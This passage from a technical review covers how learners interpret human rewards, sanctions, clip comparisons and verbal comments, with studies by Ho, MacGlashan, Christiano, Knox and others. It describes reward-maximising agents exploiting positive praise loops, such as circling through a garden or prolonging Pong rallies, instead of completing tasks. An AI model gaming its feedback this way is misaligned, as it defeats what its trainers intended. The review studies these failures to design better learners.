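where c measures how strongly the log-concavity holds. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task where the second assumption fails.

Even when the assumptions hold, the limit may be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive one for people who value later rewards less than assumed. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, their formula gives a limit of 720 on the error in the human model.

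Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these people, the error in the inferred reward fell. They saw no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the result.

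SABL has a similar but limited tolerance in the example of the inattentive trainer. A dog that assumes constant attention would still, on average, learn to reject wrong moves if the trainer watched more than about 40 per cent of the time. Below that, the silences outweigh the sanctions and the dog starts to treat wrong moves as correct. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their guarantee when its conditions do not hold could get a catastrophically wrong reward function without knowing it. The dog would not notice its error either, because it expects silence from a satisfied trainer.

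## Rewards and punishments as messages about behaviour

SABL treats a "good" or a "bad" as evidence about what the trainer wants, whereas a standard reinforcement learner treats it as something to collect or avoid. The better approach depends partly on what people mean by their feedback. Someone who gives a dog a biscuit may want it to repeat the action to get another biscuit, or may be telling it that the action was right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which fits the way people teach in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), which extended experiments from *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015).

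### A path beside a garden

The experiments use a grid of nine tiles. A cartoon dog starts at the bottom left, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, so the correct route is up, up, right, right. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of.

Ho and colleagues compare two kinds of learner. The reward-maximising learner looks for the largest discounted sum of the teacher's responses. The action-signalling learner considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

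P(target policy given feedback) ∝ P(feedback given target policy) × P(target policy)

It then takes the action that is most likely to be correct.

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each correct move, including any move out of the garden, and −1 for each wrong one. The action-signalling learner soon learns the route. The reward-maximising learner can get a higher return by going up, up and right, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. Each loop brings four rewards and two punishments. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the loop forever returns about 4.1, compared with about 3.4 for walking straight into the house.

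A teacher who wanted to train a reward maximiser could prevent this by rewarding only the last step, or by punishing steps in the garden more harshly. If people leave such positive circuits in their feedback and don't remove them when a learner exploits them, they are probably not using feedback as an incentive.

### Loops without generosity

In the first experiment, 39 online workers watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move on the grid. They responded with a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Their responses to the six moves of the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 workers gave the loop a positive total. They also seem to have known that a dog would like a positive total, since 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback.

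These workers' average response across all 24 moves was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet the feedback from 38 of them contained a loop that a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0.99 would have exploited. Knox and Stone had linked these positive circuits to trainers who praise too much. However, a circuit is positive whenever its own steps bring more reward than punishment, so an even balance of praise and sanctions overall doesn't protect a learner. Subtracting the trainer's average response would have made almost no difference here, because that average was already close to zero.

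The workers followed two main patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 responded to the kind of tile the dog stepped on, so they rewarded it for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this state training, and it creates an even simpler loop in which the dog can collect rewards by walking back and forth. In the 2015 analysis, only one participant gave feedback that would have suited a reward maximiser.

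The slider arguably mixed incentives, such as a biscuit, with messages, such as "Good dog!" Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical responses (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half only scolding and praise. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people limited to physical responses and 35 of the 40 limited to scolding and praise.

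### Praise after the dog has learned

Real teachers respond to one learner over time, and they might phase out praise once the learner succeeds. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog that improved from day to day on a fixed schedule, whatever the participants did. In a version with 37 participants, the dog did the task perfectly for two days and then walked the loop. Feedback for the loop still totalled +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total.

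In a longer version with 41 participants, the dog walked the loop after seven perfect days. The total feedback for the loop then averaged +0.19, which could differ from zero by chance. Praise for the correct steps had fallen by about 0.05 a day but was still around 0.4, where "Good dog!" counted as 0.5. So people did reduce their praise, but slowly, and a reward maximiser that found the loop early would have had days to exploit it.

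### When the learner exploits the praise

In the last three experiments, with 180 participants each, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Each participant trained one of six programs for ten simulated days, and a day ended when the learner reached the house or had taken ten steps. Four of the programs maximised reward in different ways, and two were action-signalling learners. Ho and colleagues first used simulated teachers to check that all six could learn the task in the time available. A simulated teacher that punished steps into the garden and steps backwards, and rewarded entering the house from the path, succeeded with every program.

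Human teachers successfully trained the action-signalling learners. They also got the reward maximisers to stay on the path, but those learners tended to collect praise there without going into the house. This happened whether or not the dog sometimes moved at random, and when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

Programs that were better at maximising reward were often harder to teach. In all three experiments, people had less success teaching programs that planned ahead using a model of the grid than programs that learned by trial and error. Knox and Stone had suspected something similar when their weaker planner sometimes did better than the full one.

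Ho and colleagues told the teachers that a bonus depended on how the learner performed afterwards, so the teachers had a reason to change their approach. But they did not reduce rewards for correct steps along the path any more when teaching reward maximisers than when teaching action-signalling learners. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were best able to exploit it.

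This does not necessarily conflict with Knox and Stone's maze study, where trainers of far-sighted robots gave more sanctions, because the two studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues tested for changes in the rewards for correct steps, so their test would not detect a teacher who kept praising those steps but punished backward steps harder. If teachers did this, it was not enough, since the reward maximisers still failed.

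Ten simulated days may also be too short for people to work out what kind of learner they are teaching. The experiments show what people do by default, but they don't show whether people would avoid the loop if they were told about it.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's habits

An action-signalling learner assumes that each move is either right or wrong and that the teacher will reward or punish it accordingly. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people may praise a move from one learner and punish the same move from another.

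Their participants also trained a cartoon dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched and responded to two runs of one kind and then a third run, which was always "alright". These are the average responses to the first step of the third run, on a scale from −50 to 50:

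| First two runs | Third run | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three cases, but people tended to praise it when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The first group differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage is a good model of such feedback. Written as a formula, the advantage is:

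A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one in s.

The averages only partly fit this model. A dog that always makes the same detour is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step is zero, but participants gave that step an average of −18.3. They may have been comparing it with the shortest route, or expecting the dog to improve after two rounds of training. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that people respond to the advantage in particular.

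### How a fair trainer comes to give only sanctions

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, one worth 10 and the other worth 4. If it chooses evenly, its average result is 7, so the better action has an advantage of +3 and the worse one −3. As the learner improves, the average rises and both advantages fall:

| Share of choices that are the better action | Average result | Advantage of the better action | Advantage of the worse action |
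|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | +3 | −3 |
| 80% | 8.8 | +1.2 | −4.8 |
| 95% | 9.7 | +0.3 | −5.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −6 |

Suppose the trainer comments only when an action is at least 1 better or worse than usual. With a beginner who is right half the time, she comments on every choice and gives as much praise as punishment. She stops praising once the learner gets more than five choices in six right. When the learner is right 95 per cent of the time, she comments on only one choice in 20, and every comment is a sanction, although her standards and her attitude to the learner have not changed.

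The teacher's feedback has become sparse and negative only because the learner improved. The same effect may help explain why bystanders rarely praise people for following a norm, while people who train beginners praise often.

If a third action is worth 7, the trainer's response to it can reverse as the learner improves. The action has an advantage of about +3 when the learner nearly always picks the action worth 4, but about −3 once the learner nearly always picks the action worth 10. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers deliberately reward a rough version of a trick at first and withdraw their approval when the animal can do better.

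Real trainers do not follow the table exactly. After seven perfect days, the advantage of each correct step in the garden task was zero, but people still gave each one feedback of about 0.4. They may have wanted to confirm that the dog was right, or to be kind to it. The advantage model therefore correctly predicts that praise declines, but overestimates how much.

### From a response to a new policy

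COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is the learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. A standard method of the same family has to estimate advantages from the rewards it receives. COACH leaves out this estimate and uses the trainer's response in its place. After each response it changes the policy by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α is a small step size, f is the trainer's response and π(s, a) is the probability of the action the learner took. The gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. If f is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if f is negative, less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the learner takes some actions, and so hears about them, more often than others.

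In the example with two actions, suppose that each action has one adjustable number, that its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number, and that α is 0.1. If the learner chooses each action half the time, a response of +3 to the better action or −3 to the worse one raises the better action's probability from 50 to 57 per cent. If the learner already chooses the better action 95 per cent of the time, a response of −5.7 to the worse action raises that probability to about 98 per cent, while a response of +0.3 to the better action, which is the praise our trainer no longer gives, would raise it by only about 0.01 of a percentage point.

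When the trainer gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy doesn't change. Silence can therefore slow COACH's learning but not push the policy in the wrong direction, even if the trainer has left the room. However, COACH learns nothing from silence, even when I-SABL would have.

COACH also handles generous feedback better than a reward maximiser does. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the method still works if the trainer adds any amount to f, as long as the amount depends only on the situation, not the action. If she adds 5 to both responses in the even case, the learner receives +8 for the better action and +2 for the worse one. Each response makes the action it follows more likely, but the first does so four times as strongly, and the average change is the same as before. This is only true on average, so if feedback is rare, the learner may receive +2 for the worse action several times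 before it learns that the other one gets more.

### COACH on a robot and in simulation

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send −1, +1 or +4. Nobody can respond to single actions at that speed, so COACH keeps a running record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace. It links each response to the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. After a +1 or −1, an action from a second earlier counts about a fifth as much as the latest one. After a +4, an action from a minute earlier counts more than four fifths as much. The trainer could choose whether to comment on a brief moment or on a long sequence.

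With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only three of them and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer taught a TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still, she gave it a single reward and it drove off. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, and the single reward lowered that prediction until it fell below the one for moving forward. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

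These trials show that COACH can work on a real robot, but the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew what kind of feedback COACH needs. For a controlled comparison, MacGlashan and colleagues simulated three trainers on a grid where the learner had to reach a goal without crossing a row of bad cells. Q-learning is a standard method for maximising return. Each combination ran 99 times:

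| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned well | Could fail | Did poorly without a trace, reasonably with one |
| Reward for each correct action | Did poorly, because it avoided ending the task | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| Advantage | Still failing after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

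Each method did best with the feedback it was designed for, and COACH worked with all three kinds once it had an eligibility trace. But a program computed the feedback from the true values and never withheld it, so the table doesn't show how the methods compare when feedback is sparse or one-sided.

A later version of COACH, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), uses a neural network and accepts only feedback values of −1, 0 and 1. These values indicate which way to change the policy but can't distinguish a −0.3 from a −5.7.

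### What E-COACH guarantees

The original COACH does not discount later feedback, which can lead it to the wrong policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* gives an example where going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so going right is better if γ is below 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left whatever the value of γ.

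The paper's corrected version, E-COACH, keeps a trace e of everything the learner has done in the current attempt and multiplies the response at step t by γᵗ:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α · γᵗ · f · e

The paper proves that E-COACH converges for three kinds of feedback:

- The trainer gives the task's own reward for each step. Because the trace covers the whole attempt, each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, and E-COACH makes the same changes on average as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method.
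- The trainer gives 1 if the action matches her target policy and 0 if it doesn't. The best way to collect 1s is then to follow the target policy.
- The trainer gives the advantage. Earlier actions now get credit for later advantages too, but this does no harm, because the learner's advantages average zero in every situation. In the example at 95 per cent, 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 5.7 = 0.

Convergence here means the policy settles where small changes no longer improve it, though a better policy may exist. The proofs also assume a consistent trainer.

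The proof of the guarantee for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes that the learner can go on collecting 1s for ever. But in the garden task, feedback stops at the house. With γ = 0.99, the correct route returns 3.9, while stepping back and forth between the first two path tiles returns about 50, even though half of those steps earn nothing. E-COACH would therefore favour the loop. A designer could avoid this by treating the task as continuing, which Knox and Stone also recommend.

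None of the three guarantees covers the trainer who comments only on large differences. At 95 per cent she leaves out the small praise, so her feedback averages −0.285 per choice instead of zero. E-COACH attributes these sanctions to every earlier action in the attempt. If some actions lead to longer attempts, they accumulate more negative feedback, which gives the learner an incentive to finish early. A short trace, as in the original COACH, reduces this problem but also makes the learner less able to handle delayed feedback.

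### Compared with what the person expected

The advantage compares an action with what the learner usually does, whereas Jeon and colleagues' model compares the robot's whole trajectory with the one the person expected. If the person is perfectly reliable, praise means r(actual) ≥ r(expected) and a sanction means r(expected) ≥ r(actual), where r is the hidden reward function. A sanction therefore shows only that the person would rather have seen what she expected, not that the behaviour was bad in absolute terms.

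The two comparisons agree when people expect a learner to behave as it usually does. Ho and colleagues' participants were able to form such expectations, because their ratings of the dog's ability closely matched its true ability (average correlation 0.95). The comparisons differ when someone expects improvement. A dog that repeats its detour for the third time does no worse than usual but may well do worse than its trainer hoped, which would explain the −18.3.

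If the robot does exactly what the person expected, the formula compares a trajectory with itself and gives "good" and "bad" a probability of 50 per cent each. This is true whatever the person's reward function is, so the response carries no information about it. That seems reasonable for a sanction from someone in a bad mood. But the model doesn't include silence as a possible response, although silence is probably the most common response to behaviour that meets expectations. It also treats "good" as uninformative when a trainer says it to confirm that the robot should carry on.

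A robot that wrongly guesses what a person expected can also learn the opposite of what it should. Suppose a new owner expects behaviour worth 10 because of an advertisement. The robot's usual behaviour is worth 4, and when it tries something worth 7, she says "bad". If the robot assumes that she expected its usual behaviour, it will conclude that the new behaviour is worse and return to the old one. COACH would make the same mistake because it treats her response as a negative advantage. A robot that allowed for several possible expectations would learn less from each "bad" but would be harder to mislead.

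### Where each reading fails

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives a second argument, besides the loops, against treating feedback as a reward to maximise. It describes a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences, and who keeps writing that way after the mentor has stopped reading his work. If he had learned only that clear sentences earn praise, he should stop writing them once the praise ends, just as an animal stops visiting a place where it no longer finds honey. But he has no reason to stop if he took the praise as information about good writing. A system that people will train for a week and then use for years needs to treat feedback as information too.

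The literal reading is still useful in some cases. When a learner makes a single choice with no later consequences, both readings lead to the same action. A trainer who understands that the learner maximises reward can design her feedback for it, as the simulated teacher did in the garden task. A trainer who can recognise a good result but doesn't know how to reach it can reward only the result. A reward maximiser can then search for a route on its own, whereas an action-signalling learner needs feedback on the steps.

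Interpreting rewards and punishments as messages fails when the teacher means something other than what the learner assumes. The clearest case is state training. Sixteen of 39 people rewarded steps in both directions along the path, which gives contradictory instructions to a learner that takes each reward to mean "this was the correct action". Sophie's trainers used praise to encourage her and to point at bowls. A learner that treats every sanction as a sincere correction will also adopt the teacher's mistakes and prejudices.

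Ho and colleagues think the two readings are compatible. They note that praise probably works as a signal of correctness partly because it is pleasant, since few people would think of using electric shocks to mean "correct". They also argue that children and dogs must be able to interpret feedback as communication, since people seem to teach them successfully. This is plausible, but the participants taught only cartoons, and the experiments didn't test how real children or dogs interpret rewards.

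I think the evidence on balance favours treating feedback from untrained people as a message, at least when they respond to individual steps and know which steps are right. But when the coffee robot's owner sips her sugared coffee and says "bad", she is judging a result, and she may not know which of the ten steps she would want the robot to change.

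## Judging clips and whole sequences

When the coffee robot's owner says "bad" at the end of a delivery, she gives the robot one equation for ten unknown rewards:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀ = −1

More verdicts can narrow this down. The second morning, when the robot paused instead of adding sugar and heard "good", gives it another equation. If it records "good" as +1 and subtracts the second equation from the first, the nine shared steps disappear:

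r(sugar) − r(pause) = −1 − 1 = −2

The robot can now infer that adding sugar is worse than pausing, even if some of the other steps were bad too. It still can't determine the reward for any single step. To work out every reward, it would need at least as many verdicts as there are unknown rewards, and it could never separate the rewards of two steps that always occur together.

The subtraction is valid only if lifting a mug is worth the same on both mornings, and if the owner's verdict is the sum of what the steps are worth to her. A robot with a camera also rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so it has to assume that similar situations have similar rewards.

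### Choosing between short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used these assumptions to train neural networks on much larger tasks than those in earlier work with human feedback. They collected comparisons instead of scores, because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that she couldn't compare them.

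One neural network, the reward predictor, assigns a reward r̂ to every step. It predicts the person's choice between clips A and B from the sum of these rewards in each clip:

P(A over B) = exp(Σr̂ in A) / [exp(Σr̂ in A) + exp(Σr̂ in B)]

This has the same form as Jeon and colleagues' formula for "good" and "bad". It equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the sum for A minus the sum for B. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a second network learns to act by maximising the predicted reward, and its behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

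In the simulated robot tasks, a clip covered 15 to 60 steps, so a single comparison of two clips could involve up to 120 unknown rewards. Even so, Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 comparisons from hired contractors for their system to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight robot tasks. On seven Atari games they used 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or between half an hour and five hours per task.

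People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and the reward predictor estimated the reward for the rest. But the predictor was reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

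Choosing a clip length involves a compromise. In the robot tasks, the system learned much more from a comparison of two clips than from a comparison of two single frames, but it learned less per frame. People also need some time to understand even a very short clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest length at which the time people needed grew in proportion to the clip's length.

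### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose both clips last L steps and we add a constant c to the reward for every step. Each sum grows by cL, and the difference stays the same:

(Σr̂ in A + cL) − (Σr̂ in B + cL) = Σr̂ in A − Σr̂ in B

Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length, so these comparisons can't show whether an ordinary step is worth −1 or +1, however many are collected. In a task that ends at a goal, this difference determines whether the learner heads for the goal or avoids it. Clips of different lengths would help, because the constant would be added more times for the longer clip.

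Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed the endings from their tasks, because an ending gives the learner a hint about the task that no person provided. A simulated robot that fell over, for instance, received a penalty and carried on. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the unknown constant may partly explain why researchers so often fix the length of tasks. In their own grid tasks with endings, the summed-reward model performed extremely badly until they added a workaround.

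### Judging decisions instead of sums

In Enduro, a racing game, the system trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the game's own points. Christiano and colleagues explain that people favoured any progress towards passing another car, while the points come only from passing it. The people comparing clips apparently judged what a clip was leading to as well as the reward in it.

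Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the expected return from situation s if the agent acts perfectly from there on. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts perfectly. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to it. The advantage in COACH compares an action with what the learner usually does, whereas regret compares it with the best the learner could have done. The predicted choice is

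P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B))

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a delivery van that receives a reward of −1 for each move, +1 for each coin and +50 for reaching its goal. In a similar example, with numbers added here, the van starts six moves from the goal, so its best possible return is 44. In clip A, it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, which do not reappear. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal.

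| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the three moves | 0, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Sum of rewards | −1 | −3 |
| Distance from the goal at the end | 9 moves | 3 moves |
| Best return from there | 41 | 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |
| Chance of being chosen, by summed reward | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | 2% | 98% |

If people judge by regret, their choices also contain information about the constant. If each move were worth +1 instead of −1, entering the goal would be a mistake, and people would prefer clips in which the van stayed out. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always determine which policies are best if people judge by regret, but may not if they judge by summed reward.

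The two models also make different predictions when luck affects the outcome. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high reward, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision, so a person who judges by regret will not favour the clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how an experimenter trains them or asks the question.

### What people chose

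Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 online workers, who compared three-move snippets of driving on a ten-by-ten delivery map. The workers first learned the rewards, which the instructions gave in dollars, and practised driving the van. The researchers fitted two models to the choices, one based on regret and one on summed reward. They adjusted only the scale of the rewards in each model, then tested it on choices not used for fitting. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The geometric mean probability assigned to the choices people made was therefore about 57 per cent for the regret model and 54 per cent for the summed-reward model.

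Regret therefore describes these people's choices better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. This may be partly because the regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, and the map made the best route hard to see. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

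With about 180 choices or more, both the regret model and the summed-reward model produced near-perfect driving, but with about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), if people judge clips by regret but a learner assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the negative of each action's regret and treats this as the reward. For the van, it would assign 0 to each move in clip B and −1, −1 and −2 to the moves in clip A. If it learned these numbers exactly, maximising their sum would still favour good driving, because perfect decisions add up to zero and any mistake makes the total negative. This helps explain why the summed-reward assumption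 has worked well in practice. But the numbers measure how good each move is on this map rather than what the goal is worth, so they could mislead the van if a road closed.

Calculating regret takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the best possible behaviour for every candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using policies prepared beforehand. *SP3O* (2026) describes a model between the two, in which people extrapolate from a clip to what would follow, without making all of the regret model's assumptions.

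Designers can also try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the summed reward or the regret of each clip, and trained others to judge by one of them. Both groups came to follow the intended model closely. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some models and settings. Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already have the reward function. Training people doesn't require knowing the reward function, but when participants applied their training to a new task, those trained on one of the models no longer followed it, possibly because they were tired.

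### Choosers with mistaken beliefs

The regret model also assumes that people know how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Clip A shows it taking one step to the left, and clip B shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Each step gives a reward of −1, so a person who added up the rewards would choose A. Someone who cares about progress would choose B, unless she believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

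Suppose she does believe this and chooses A, but the robot knows that the left edge is a dead end. If the robot assumes that she judges by regret and knows the grid as well as it does, it will mistake her belief about what will happen for what she wants, and conclude that there is something valuable at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy's alternative scores each clip by its bootstrapped return:

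score = sum of rewards in the clip + V(final situation)

V is the person's estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow the clip, and the learner infers it along with the rewards. The learner can separate the two because a situation's reward counts wherever that situation occurs in a clip, while V counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same situation, V cancels, and the choice between them depends only on the rewards.

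They prove that this recovers the person's goal if she imagines how each clip would continue and prefers the one whose continuation she would like better. The theorem concerns trajectories that never end, so an unknown constant does not matter. It also requires her to believe that a clip's effects eventually wear off, which excludes someone who thinks a crash would permanently disable the robot.

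Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on simulated choosers. Both had the same goal, which was for a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid, but one had the false belief that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce its error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it was estimating only 50 numbers. That test excluded pairs of clips that ended in the same place. Learning was faster when only those pairs were used.

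The method also works if people judge only by the sum of rewards, since the learner can then set V to zero. But if they judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs about the world, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover their goal.

### When the right action depends on the past

All these models give an action in a given situation the same reward each time. That is not enough for Arnold and colleagues' caregiving robot, which may lift a patient only if she agreed beforehand. A person comparing two-second clips of the robot lifting the patient would not know which to prefer without also seeing the patient's answer.

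In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) turned the example into a simulation. At each step the robot either gives care or does not. The patient signals consent on 10 per cent of steps, withdraws it on another 10 per cent, and gives no signal on the rest. The robot should always follow her most recent signal, but its description of the situation includes only the current signal, if any, and whether it gave care on the previous step.

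The robot learned from demonstrations, not from praise or sanctions. In each of 500 trials, a program that correctly followed the rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Inverse reinforcement learning then inferred a reward function from them, and the robot acted on it. In every trial, the robot gave care without consent or withheld care the patient wanted on 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

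In Kasenberg and colleagues' simulation, the current situation records what the robot did on the previous step. A robot could therefore obey any new signal and otherwise repeat its previous action. After the first signal, this fixed policy would always be right, provided that the robot never slipped. So their conclusion that the correct behaviour depends on information missing from the current situation is not quite true of the simulation.

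The robot seems to have failed because the inferred reward depended only on the situation. In this simulation, the next situation depends on the robot's action and on chance, but not on the previous situation. A reward based only on situations therefore favours giving care in every situation or in none, and either policy is wrong about half the time. The trials show that this kind of reward cannot express the rule, but they leave open whether another kind could.

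The broader argument does not depend on the simulation. Designers could add the patient's latest answer to the description of the situation, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers would then need to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and that knowing this is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Recording the entire past would spare designers from choosing what to include, but the robot would never meet the same situation twice and so could not apply what it had learned.

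The reply is more convincing for norms that nobody has thought of than for consent, which a designer of caregiving robots would surely include. The learner could also work out for itself what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to search for explicit rules about sequences of events, such as "after consent, give care until the patient withdraws it". They admit that the search is slow, and they report no test of it on the consent task. They also accept that a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, might work, although people would find its rule harder to inspect. Christiano and colleagues also mention that a reward predictor could use a recurrent network to take the whole sequence into account.

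### Saying which step was wrong

A person who gives feedback in words can specify which step she means, so the robot doesn't have to infer it. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses the language model GPT-4o to turn written comments into labels for particular steps. If someone writes "steps 1 and 2 are correct" and "go above the clock", the model labels the first two positions and the one above the clock as good. The learner then updates its reward estimates for those positions and plans a new route.

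They tested this with 26 participants, who gave 772 pieces of feedback. A simulated agent took ten steps through a room with furniture, and the participants could see the path it was supposed to follow. Each run allowed four rounds of feedback. The table shows how often the agent's final route matched the path exactly:

| Feedback | Source | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| One correct score for the whole route, applied to every step | Automatic | 0% |
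| A correct score for each step | Automatic | 25.0% |
| A remark on how good the whole route was | People | 0% |
| A choice between two routes | People | 0% |
| Free comments | People | 0% |
| Free comments, with guidelines | People | 25.5% |

Scores were correct in both automatic conditions, but scoring each step left the agent with less than half as many wrong steps as spreading one score over the whole trajectory. The number of wrong steps is also a fairer way to compare the human conditions, because an exact match is a strict test. By that measure, comments with guidelines did significantly better than choices between routes (p = 0.0024), while comments without guidelines did about as well as choices (p = 0.55).

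The guidelines mattered because people naturally described what they could see. One participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the language model had no information about the path or the star. The guidelines required people to refer to numbered steps or furniture instead. Even with the guidelines, only 70.6 per cent of the labels were correct. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also gave the same comments to five language models. Labels that all five produced were correct 84 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for labels that only one produced. A designer could therefore discard labels on which the models disagree.

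Comments can also mention places that the agent has never visited. After one round, agents given guided comments did better than agents given a correct score for each step. The scores covered only steps the agents had taken, so part of the benefit of comments came from advice about where to go next rather than from dividing blame more accurately. The comparison also counts rounds rather than effort, and a comment of about 17 words probably takes longer to give than a choice between two routes.

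Asking about particular steps also changed the balance between praise and sanctions. Remarks about the whole route were mostly negative, whereas guided comments produced 1.25 positive labels for every negative one. This makes sense if most routes contained an error but also many correct steps. A trainer whose feedback seems entirely negative may only be answering a question that is too broad.

People often give broad feedback even when they can write whatever they like. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one taught the other which objects to collect. The teacher's messages included a general verdict such as "good job" in 63 per cent of rounds, described what was valuable in 34 per cent, and named a better action in only 6 per cent. Teachers also moved from descriptions to verdicts as their partners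 improved.

The method that Sumers and colleagues built applies "good job" to everything the learner has just collected, but "yellow is bad" only to yellow objects, including ones the learner has not yet seen. The coffee robot could likewise apply "no sugar" to every cup it makes. But if the coffee is cold, the robot's owner may not know whether the robot brewed it too cool or took too long in the hall, and a verbal complaint will not tell the robot which.

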